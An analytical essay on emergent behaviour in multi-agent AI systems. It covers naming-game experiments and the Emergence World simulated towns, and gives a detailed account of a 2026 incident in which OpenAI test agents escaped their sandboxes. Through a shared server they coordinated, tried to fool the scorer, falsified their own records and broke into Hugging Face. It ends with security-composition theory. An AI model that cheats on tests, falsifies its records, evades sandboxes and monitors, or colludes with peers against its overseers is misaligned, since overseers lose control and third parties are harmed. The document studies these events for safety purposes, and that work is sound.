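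Agents can also interact without sending messages, by leaving marks in a place that others use later. Biologists call this stigmergy and have long studied it in termites, which add soil where earlier deposits attract them. For AI agents, the marks can be shared files, notes or entries in a common memory. Cognizant AI Lab's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents have limited lifespans but the texts they leave behind persist, including one by a dying agent that began "I WAS HERE". According to the company, later agents built on the work of earlier ones. Through such marks, an agent can still influence others after it has been removed, including agents that start later.

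Conformity is a third way for behaviour to spread. Weng, Chen and Wang tested it in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) by showing a model other agents' answers to a reasoning problem before it answered. Models often abandoned a correct answer when the others agreed on a wrong one, and larger majorities had a stronger effect. Copying can be sensible when the others know more, but if most agents have copied one early answer, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that answer.

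Agents may instead become less alike. An agent that happens to fix a bug early will have notes about that part of the program, so the others have reason to send it the next bug in that part. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish such emergent interaction from role-based interaction, in which a designer assigns the roles. Riedl's guessing game mixed the two, since the agents received personas but worked out for themselves how to complement one another.

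Agents in the same group can both specialise and copy one another. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on mathematics problems. Specialised roles formed, and some agents found ways to cheat. Cheating then spread suddenly through the group. Other agents tried to counter the cheaters but had no tools to stop them. Because all the agents ran on the same model, a single label such as "honest" or "dishonest" could not have described how that model behaves in a group.

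Agents also bring habits from training into settings that their developers didn't have in mind. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for instance by making a test program exit early and report success. Once the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users in other tests. These effects largely disappeared if the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in that setting. This fits Betley and colleagues' comparison, in which the context of an action affected what a model learned from it.

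Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported in 2026 that agents given ordinary office tasks sometimes worked around security controls without being asked to. If a single agent does this, the problem lies in that agent. The behaviour becomes emergent if, for example, one agent finds and records a way around a control, and others use it to do something none of them could have done alone.

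### Naming conventions in groups of agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, uses a naming game to study how interaction among language models produces a group-level pattern. In the main experiments, 24 agents shared a list of ten letters to use as names. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name without seeing the other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

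Groups of agents running on each of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, settled on a single name. No agent could see the whole group or had the task of bringing it to agreement. When two agents choose the same name, they tend to use it again, so their next partners are more likely to encounter it. Through this feedback, one name replaces the others.

The second result is that a group can favour one name even when its members show no preference. The researchers tested agents with no memory of earlier rounds and found pairs of names between which the agents had no preference. Groups choosing between the same two names still ended up with one of them far more often than the other.

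Suppose, for example, that agents with no history choose the names A and B equally often. After a mismatch, an agent that said B switches with probability 0.6, but one that said A switches with probability 0.4. Half of the pairs mismatch in the first round, and both agents in those pairs then say A with probability 0.6 in their next round. If agents that matched repeat the same name, the share of A rises from 50% to 55% after one round, and later rounds can increase it further. A test of agents' first choices misses this bias because the bias is in how they respond to a mismatch.

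The collective bias therefore isn't strong emergence. A researcher could measure how a single agent responds to various invented histories, then use those responses to simulate the group. The prediction would fail only if the tests left out the situations that interaction creates, as testing a single Game of Life cell on an empty board does.

The third experiment added committed agents, which always used a new name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group abandoned its established name. The share required ranged from about 2% to about 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which name was already established.

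### The first Emergence World study

The naming game has only one kind of action. In 2026, Emergence, a New York startup, studied agents in simulated towns, where they could do so many things that the causes of their behaviour are hard to separate. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the first study. Ten agents lived in each town for 15 days. They had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, more than 120 tools, and memories that included a diary and a record of their relationships. They needed energy to survive. At the town hall they could propose rules and vote on them, and a proposal passed with 70% approval.

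The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the tools let agents punch, steal and burn down buildings. Five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four of them ran on one model each, and the fifth mixed the four models. These are the main results, with crimes as given in Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's web page about the study:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
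|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all died within 7 days) | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all died in about 4 days) | 183 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

Only the models differed between the first four towns, so the differences in outcome are probably due to the models, provided those differences are larger than the variation between runs of one model. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times" and saw a consistent overall pattern, but they report figures from only one run per town. One run can be misleading when outcomes fall into separate groups, as Zhao and colleagues show in their work on random starting points. Akkil and colleagues also used cheaper models rather than each company's best, and they say they make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

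The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, so the number of crimes doesn't measure everything that went wrong. In 18 verified cases, an agent that still had credits claimed to have none, and often begged others for some. Akkil and colleagues checked such claims against the record of credits because the language model they used to detect deception had made many mistakes. In the mixed town, for example, they could confirm only 12 of the model's 28 reports of deception. The model had flagged some agents for truthfully reporting thefts.

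### Did agents change in mixed company?

The study's most important claim for emergence, drawn from the mixed town, is that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift. On its web page, the company goes further and says that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, adopted intimidation and theft in mixed groups.

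The study's crime counts provide only weak evidence about Claude. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. If the ten agents in the Claude town had been as active and had broken rules at the same rate, they would have committed about 15 violations, but they committed none. That difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if violations were independent. However, three acts by one agent are closer to one observation than to three, and Kade may have been responding to scarcity or an attack rather than adopting a norm.

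The paper's figures also allow a rough test of whether the mixed town was just the sum of its members. If every agent had broken rules at the rate its model showed in its own town, there would have been about 385 violations, given how often each model's agents acted in the mixed town. The paper's count for individual agents is 237, lower than the web page's 352. Most of the gap between 385 and 237 comes from the three Grok agents, which committed 10 violations instead of about 105. Living with other models seems to have reduced violations, the opposite of the effect the web page emphasises. However, this comparison is between single runs, and the Grok rate comes from a town that collapsed within days.

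Violation rates also differed greatly between agents running on the same model. Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. Flora broke rules in 7.8% of her actions, Mira in 3.1%, and the third agent, Anchor, in 0.6%. Akkil and colleagues conclude that violation rates follow the model rather than the role, but the thirteenfold difference between Flora and Anchor, who ran on the same model in the same town, suggests that roles, histories or relationships matter too.

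Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint. The deaths of agents could be a simpler explanation, because the web page says crime levelled off when seven of the ten had died. Mira had cast the deciding vote for her own removal, and Verdict, a technology news site, reports that she also voted to remove her partner after both had turned to arson. If the most frequent offenders are gone, crime can stop rising even if none of the survivors has changed. Tracking crimes per living agent over time would help to distinguish these explanations.

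According to the web page, agent societies also reach tipping points, where coordination either succeeds fully or collapses. Establishing that would require varying one condition in small steps, as Ashery and colleagues did with the size of the committed minority. The study didn't do this and reported only one run for each of its five towns, so it can't establish the claim.

Emergence has a commercial interest in these findings. It builds autonomous agents, and systems to coordinate them, for businesses, according to Verdict. Its co-founder Satya Nitta argues from the study that safeguards inside a model can't keep agents predictable, and that agents need a separate safety layer based on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system obeys stated rules. The company's interest is a reason to rely more on the paper's cautious wording than on the web page. It doesn't make the data wrong,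 and the company has released its prompts and logs for others to check.

### The second study and its invented phrases

Emergence released a second study in September 2026. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that it covered eight towns of ten agents each for 16 days. Seven towns ran on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth mixed several. The Grok town again died out on the fourth day. Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026) notes that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

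The researchers also staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that in one case agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. This resembles the conformity that Weng and colleagues measured, but these agents could act on the shared error.

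Most of the press coverage concerned language. Agents coined phrases that others adopted. In the GPT town, "clean null" came to mean that someone had checked for a signal and confirmed there was none, and agents used it 863 times. In the mixed town, "cold read" meant an independent check to settle a dispute, and agents there used it 1,472 times. According to La Nación, the researchers couldn't understand nearly 55% of messages in the Gemini town at the peak, about 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town. In the Qwen and Mistral towns, the figure almost always stayed below 5%.

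Nitta told the journal *Science* that there was clear evidence of agents trying to be less transparent than the company expected, Exame reports. He also said the company didn't know exactly why they communicated this way. The second statement weakens the first, because a message can be hard to follow without anyone hiding its meaning. People who work together for weeks also develop shorthand that outsiders can't follow, mostly because it saves effort. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) rejects the popular reading of the study, but agrees with Nitta that people can observe messages without understanding them.

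Saving effort can't be the whole explanation either. The Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация* says that GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while Gemini agents became wordier and used a lot of jargon. The share of messages that researchers can't understand may therefore reflect several changes. It also depends on the reader, since someone who had followed a town from its first day would probably understand more than someone who started reading the log on the tenth day.

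Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, connects these phrases with the naming experiments and with the shorthand of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He points out that Emergence neither told its agents to invent expressions nor rewarded them for it. In the naming game, by contrast, agents earned points for agreeing. The Emergence study therefore suggests that conventions can form without an explicit reward, but its design makes it much harder to find out what caused them.

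### Imitation, prompts and how to tell

A sceptic can say that agents in a simulated town behave like characters in a story because they learned from stories. Human writing is full of feuds, elections and groups with their own slang, so a language model given a name, a personality, a scarce resource and a tool for arson is perhaps likely to produce similar drama.

Barrie and Törnberg made a version of this objection to the naming experiment in *Emergent LLM Behaviors Are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* (2025). The naming game is well known in the scientific literature that models learn from. Barrie and Törnberg found that models could recognise the game from its description and knew how it usually ends, and concluded that the agents may have been recalling a known result instead of producing a new one. Ashery and her co-authors replied that leaked knowledge is a real concern but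 doesn't rule out emergent dynamics, which differed from model to model in their experiments.

The reply seems stronger for some results than for others. If a model's training data shows that the game ends in agreement, the model may be more likely to agree, so agreement alone is weak evidence. But the data wouldn't show which letter a particular group will choose, and the agents couldn't discuss it. It is also hard to see how published papers could have supplied a different tipping threshold for each model. Earlier work gives another reason to take the mechanism seriously. In 2006, Baronchelli and his colleagues showed that very simple programs, which had never learned from any text, reach a shared vocabulary through the same kind of feedback. Conventions can therefore form without imitation of human writing, though language models could still form them by imitation.

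A group's behaviour can be emergent even if its agents' tendencies come from imitation, provided the behaviour depends on interaction between them. Similarly, the glider in the Game of Life is emergent even though the cells' rules were set in advance. The objection succeeds only if each agent would have done the same thing without the others. For example, if all ten agents in a town prefer the same phrase because the model they share tends to produce it, the phrase's popularity is a resultant, like the weight of a pile of sand.

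The same reasoning applies to prompts, which are part of the agent. Behaviour that follows from the prompt in a single agent is component behaviour, and only what interaction adds to it is emergent. Akkil and colleagues used the same prompts in every town, so prompts alone can't explain why the towns differed. But the design doesn't show how much violence there would have been if the agents had not had tools for punching and arson.

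Several controls would help to separate the explanations:

| Control | Result that favours imitation or the prompt | Result that favours emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Run each agent alone, with the same prompt and as many steps | The behaviour appears anyway | It appears only in groups |
| Replace live messages with recordings from another run, so that agents can read but not influence others | The behaviour is unchanged | It weakens or disappears |
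| Repeat the run many times with the same model | The same phrase or norm wins almost every time | Different runs settle on different ones |
| Disguise the task and use invented words | The behaviour disappears | It remains |
| Reword the prompt and remove personas and suggestive tools | The behaviour changes with the wording | It survives most changes |
| Keep the agents but change who can read whose messages | The behaviour is unchanged | It changes with the connections |

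No single row is enough to decide between the two explanations. For example, the collective bias that Ashery and colleagues found makes one name win in most runs, so it fails the third test even though it comes from interaction. Running the agents alone would have shown that they had no such preference individually. A group may also develop a new habit only because a suggestive prompt started it, and then both explanations are partly right.

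The recordings in the second row are especially useful because they remove feedback while keeping the text that agents read realistic. If an agent in a Mistral town starts to write "the ledger remembers" after reading recorded messages that contain it, that shows that agents copy phrases. If the phrase becomes much more common when agents can answer one another than when they read recordings, the difference measures what feedback adds. Repeated runs would show whether "the ledger remembers" was a convention of one town or a phrase the model tends to produce in any town.

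## The 2026 incident in which isolated OpenAI agents coordinated

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the naming game and the simulated towns, this was not set up to study groups, so it shows what agents may do when nobody has asked them to interact. However, it is a single case without experimental controls.

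In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and on the training that preceded it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

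### The test and the shared server

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a specified flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for several days, and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

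The sandboxes shared one server, Artifactory, from which agents could install software packages. Agents could also leave traces on it that other agents could see. The agents therefore formed a multi-agent system in the sense used here, although OpenAI had not designed them as one.

Many agents had tasks that they probably couldn't complete. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

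About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

### From one note to a message board

An agent left the first note during a training run on 12 May. It needed a file it couldn't reach, guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a request on the server. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own. This was stigmergy, or interaction through lasting marks. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they didn't have to break in. By 26 May, agents were using information from the notes to help them reach the internet.

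On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server. OpenAI's staff investigated and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff switched to a clean copy on 6 July, which erased every message, and restarted the tests the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes this as OpenAI discovering the messages and revoking the agents' ability to post. But according to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and its significance, which suggests they were repairing a compromised server rather than trying to break up a group.

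On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started a new board. It had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that other agents were using the same server, so it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 didn't know that other agents had started a smaller board hours earlier by a different method.

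Agents separately invented a board twice on one day, which suggests that individual agents already tended to start one. OpenAI adds that it had trained the internal model during the weeks when the first board existed. Wiping the server removed the messages but not anything the model had learned from using them.

### Division of labour

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Within an hour of the board's first message, one agent suggested how the test generated its flags, and another later confirmed it. Any agent could then produce the correct flag without solving its task. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for not using the specified flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.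 Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the scorer they expected.

Adding agents didn't correct this mistake. Nearly all of them ran on the same model and could read the same paper, and agents that already believed in the strict scorer told newcomers about it. Agreement among hundreds of agents therefore added little evidence.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder, whose budget was running down, sent it a file of notes. The new agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents were to work on replacing the programs they had to attack, others on altering the records of their actions, and others on interfering with the grading.

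The figures in Wijk and colleagues' report suggest a looser organisation than the "sprawling hierarchy" that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes. The successor sent about 20% of all assignments at first and about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the successor, directly or through others.

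The agents also developed rules for sharing tools and files. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a plan, and called the agent responsible for a piece of work its "owner". In one team, an agent wanted to replace a missing file whose owner wasn't responding. It looked at how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and then went ahead.

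Agents sometimes invented a convention more than once before it spread. One set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. Five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others began to use mailboxes. Their spread is weaker evidence than the naming game that feedback alone can establish a convention, because a mailbox is useful in itself on a crowded board, while any letter would have worked equally well as the shared name in the game.

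### Goals adopted from other agents

An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't watch its own grading. To get around this, agents near the end of their budgets left behind programs that would report to the board when the scorer ran. One of these reports revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The agent that left the program gained nothing from it and risked failing its own task.

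Other experiments were likely to end the run of the agent that tried them. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, and some recruiters applied pressure. One agent promised to run such an experiment, telling itself, "We should obey collective." When it later tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues describe much of this as altruism towards peers, but the sacrifice was often small because many volunteers had little budget left or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. Agents may also have mistaken messages from peers for instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained them to collaborate in some cases, but the investigators had no mandate to look into this.

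The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same projects. On 9 July, the founder asked on the board for Hugging Face login details, because the site hosted a restricted dataset that might be useful. The next day, another agent found working login details exposed on the internet and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal data. After a second agent reproduced the result, hundreds of others switched to the attack. The share of agents already active on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

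Such a fast rise could be contagion, or it could be copies of one model reacting alike to the same news without influencing one another. Wijk and colleagues used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The labels can overlap, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they judged the attack useful, and the board mainly supplied the news and the means. Peer behaviour did influence some agents. One noted that the attack was outside its task's scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

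The two reports disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think most were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scorer. An agent looking for its own solution is still pursuing the goal OpenAI gave it, though by cheating, whereas finding a general way to fool the scorer was a joint project for agents with many different tasks. Wijk and colleagues seem to have the better case, since the board could already produce the flags, but they accept that the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

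At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, and the investigators don't know why. All eleven agents they had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool. In a separate post, OpenAI says that it enables such features in only a fraction of cases and intends its agents to be isolated in most training and evaluation. It believes that the models learned from this training that collaborating helps, and then collaborated where the tool was switched off.

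To test this, the company searched the reasoning recorded during past training. It found that some agents had written notes on shared systems, often as a memory aid for themselves, and that other agents had found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. Training then reinforced the behaviour. During one training run, however, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. The behaviour therefore probably existed before that run, which may have taught the model to use it in more serious ways. A stronger test would compare this model with one that had no multi-agent training, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

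OpenAI also blames the impossible tasks, the model's persistence and messages from peers, and calls this combination rare. The attack may have been rare, but several researchers at the company told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

### How far to trust the outside investigation

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of their data came from 7 July or later. The notes in May and a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems were out of scope, so only OpenAI's account, of the two, covers them. The investigators also couldn't run the main model themselves.

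OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

On the second visit they had roughly 285 transcripts, which contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board, by their estimate. They didn't learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. They found falsification in about 7% of transcripts, always as small tests, though they can't rule out tampering they failed to detect.

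How Wijk and colleagues analysed the transcripts matters more for the question of emergence. There was far too much text for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The researchers warn that the summaries may therefore exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. This affects the accounts of teamwork more than the message counts, which depend much less on an AI's judgement.

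### In which sense the behaviour was emergent

Much of what the group did had already appeared in agents acting alone. The table compares the two, using both reports:

| Behaviour | In single agents | What interaction added |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a task | In training, an agent told to recreate a hidden program gained access to it and copied it. | Agents received methods that they had not found themselves. |
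| Using other people's logins at Hugging Face | On 13 May, an agent used an exposed one to look for a missing file. | Hundreds of agents used shared logins and built on one another's access. |
| Writing notes on shared systems | Agents did this to store information for themselves. | Replies, assignments, mailboxes and vetoes. |
| Learning how the scorer runs | An agent can't observe its own grading, because it has already stopped. | Reports from finished agents reached others that were still running. |

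The last row is the clearest case of emergence. The limit applies to every agent, however capable, because each one stops when it submits. Only a group whose members finish at different times can collect and use this information. The ability is therefore new in Ryan's sense, in which a property appears only when the description covers more components.

The break-in is a less certain case. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably couldn't have reached alone. But they say this is hard to judge without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. The group never found a general way past the scorer during the period the researchers studied. OpenAI attributes the main chain of steps in the break-in to an instance of its internal model, so although 700 agents joined the attack, it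 may have needed far fewer.

Agents also formed boards in May, twice on 8 July and in several other places during the incident, even though they used different methods and OpenAI had wiped the server in between. Board formation is therefore robust in Butterfield's sense. The choice of Hugging Face as the main target on 11 July seems to have depended more on chance, since it followed from what one agent happened to find.

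Applying Bedau's definition requires knowing how much simulation it would have taken to predict the rest, and nobody knows that. Finding out would take many repeated runs, including some in which agents could read an old copy of the board but not add to it. OpenAI has shut down the main model and restricted access to it, so these experiments may never happen.

OpenAI has instead tested changing the agents by giving them the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, this reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Even a low rate per agent may be too high for a large group. If 2% of 20,000 agents would otherwise have tried to break out, a hundredfold reduction would still leave four, which could matter because a single agent started the main board.

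### Who could have seen it coming

The incident surprised Cotra, although she studies risks from AI professionally. She has written that, before the investigation, she assumed a few agents had escaped separately or one agent had launched several helpers. She thought the agents wanted to steal answers and that reports of them leaving notes for each other might be garbled. She had not expected them to take risks for one another or to go to such lengths to falsify their records. OpenAI's first public statement gave little reason to expect a large group, since it attributed the incident to a combination of the company's models, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

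Her surprise shows that a well-informed outsider didn't anticipate the group, but people inside OpenAI had more evidence. Around 26 May, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a security alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised board to move through the network. They decided the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the server.

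Someone who had put these signals together by 7 July could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would look for one another again if they still shared a server where they could leave messages. They could also have expected the agents to try to reach the internet and Hugging Face, where agents had already used exposed logins in May. They couldn't have predicted which agent would coordinate the others, how many would join or on what day the attack would begin. But nobody needed those details to decide to give each agent a separate server or postpone the test.

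OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the system would catch a group that behaved differently.

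## Why secure components can make an insecure system

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tested instructions and software meant to make each agent less likely to break into anything. Making every component safe guarantees a safe system only if safety is compositional, meaning that a system always has it if each component does. Some properties are compositional. For example, if no program on a computer ever deletes a file, the programs together never delete one.

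For many security rules, components that each obey the rule can break it when combined. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A program that only reads files obeys this rule, and so does a program that only uses the network. But if the first passes a file's text to the second, which sends it out, the pair breaks the rule. According to *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*, a research project page on CPS-VO, attackers have exploited interactions between components in web browsers, network protocols and system software.

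### A message and a random pad

A secret can also leak when no single component's output reveals it. Suppose one component holds the secret four-bit message 1011. Another component picks four random bits, called a pad, such as 0110. It publishes the pad and also gives it to the first component, which publishes the exclusive-or of the message and the pad (1 where the bits differ, 0 where they match). The result is 1101. Anyone who sees both outputs can recover the message by taking their exclusive-or.

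The pad alone reveals nothing about the message, because the component that picked it never saw the message. The result, 1101, also reveals nothing on its own, because exactly one pad would have produced it from each of the 16 possible messages, and all pads are equally likely. But anyone who has both can take the exclusive-or of 0110 and 1101 to recover the message, 1011, so all the information about the message is synergy.

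Two copies of a secure component can also be insecure together. If both encrypt different messages with the same secret pad, anyone who compares the outputs can cancel out the pad and see exactly where the messages differ.

The component that holds the message is safe only if the rest of the system keeps the pad secret and never reuses it. Someone testing the component alone would probably supply a fresh pad and keep it secret, and so would not see either failure.

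### Noninterference and McCullough's result

Whether a system built from secure components is itself secure depends on what "secure" means. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition, called noninterference, that covers indirect leaks. A system satisfies it if deleting the secret inputs from any sequence of inputs would not change anything an outsider sees. For example, a file server violates noninterference if it shows outsiders a "disk full" error when secret files have filled the disk, even if no outsider can open those files. A malicious program on the server could use such errors to signal to an accomplice.

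This definition works only for systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes a more general version called deducibility security, under which an outsider cannot rule out any sequence of secret inputs from what they can observe.

Daryl McCullough, one of the report's co-authors, had investigated in the late 1980s whether such properties survive when systems are connected. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that they may not. The 1996 report gives an example with two systems, A and B:

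- A receives secret messages and also sends some of its own at random. At some point it publishes "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" according to how many secret messages it has sent and received in total.
- B does the same, but doesn't choose when to stop. It waits for a "stop" signal from outside.

An outsider who sees A publish "odd" learns nothing about its secret inputs, because A may have received one message and sent none, or received none and sent one. The same is true of B, so both systems are deducibility secure.

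Now suppose A and B are connected so that each sends all its messages to the other. Each message between them adds one to both totals, so the totals would be equal without secret messages from outside. If they exchange three messages and someone outside also sends A one secret message, A has counted four and publishes "even", while B has counted three and publishes "odd". The reports disagree exactly when the number of secret messages from outside is odd, so a disagreement proves to any outsider that at least one such message arrived.

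The random number of messages between A and B works like the pad. B publishes whether that number is odd or even, and A publishes whether the number plus the secret is odd or even. This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that people can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

McCullough also found a stronger condition, restrictiveness, that does compose. Brackin and colleagues explain it using a weakness in B. After a secret input, A can always send a message before it stops, which restores the original parity. But B may receive "stop" immediately after a secret input, before it can send anything, and the secret input then changes its report. Restrictiveness rules this out. It requires, roughly, that if two states of a system differ only in secret information, the system responds to the same visible inputs with the same visible outputs from either state,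 and the resulting states again differ only in secret information.

*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents restrictiveness as a property that any system built from restrictive parts also has. The proof works because a secret difference inside one part never changes the visible messages it sends. The other part therefore receives the same visible messages, and its own visible behaviour doesn't change either. But restrictiveness rules out some systems that are secure on their own, including B.

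Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition if there is no feedback between the systems. A and B send messages to each other, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The pad example leaks without feedback, but it doesn't contradict the theorem because the component that holds the message never satisfied noninterference. With a fixed pad, changing the message changes the component's output.

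### Properties of sets of runs

A run is a complete record of what a system does on one occasion. One can check the rule about files and the network by looking at each run separately. Checking noninterference requires comparing runs, because a run with secret inputs is acceptable only if the system could also have produced a run with the same visible events and no secret inputs. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on a system's whole set of possible runs a "hyperproperty". Their other example is a limit on the average response time over all runs. Whether a ten-second delay is acceptable then depends on how fast the system was in other runs.

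Zakinthinos and Lee had described confidentiality in a similar way in *A General Theory of Security Properties* (1997). From what they observe, an outsider can list every run that would have looked the same. The system preserves confidentiality if this list always contains enough different runs that the outsider can't tell which secret events took place. Zakinthinos and Lee followed this with a 1998 paper on emergent properties.

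This explains how connecting two systems can break a property that each one has. Each system still does only what it could do alone, but it loses some of its possible runs because its behaviour has to fit the other's. Losing runs can break a rule that requires certain runs to exist, but not a rule about one component's own actions that can be checked on each run separately. For example, without any secret inputs, A alone could publish "even" and B alone could publish "odd". Once they are connected, they can publish both reports in the same run only if there are secret inputs from outside.

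Clarkson and Schneider show the same effect in a single program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Nothing determines which of the three it chooses, and its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the options that output a fixed 0 or a fixed 1, the remaining program outputs the secret every time, although it does nothing that the original program couldn't do.

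Some hyperproperties are preserved under composition. Restrictiveness, which also requires certain runs to exist, is one. Another is Zakinthinos and Lee's "perfect security property", which they prove to be the weakest condition that prevents any flow of information from secret users to outsiders. However, they count information as flowing only if an observation rules out some secret events, so the property allows an observation that makes one secret 99% likely but leaves others possible.

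Xu (2014), in *Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity*, calls a security property emergent if a system has it and its components don't. He counts hyperproperties as an example because checking them requires several runs. That seems mistaken, since several runs of one program are not interacting components, and a single program can violate a hyperproperty such as noninterference. His other examples fit better. For instance, some cryptographic protocols that let several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs are provably secure when run alone but insecure when other protocols run at the same time, partly because an attacker can then choose the order of messages. Extra assumptions, such as an honest majority, can make them secure again.

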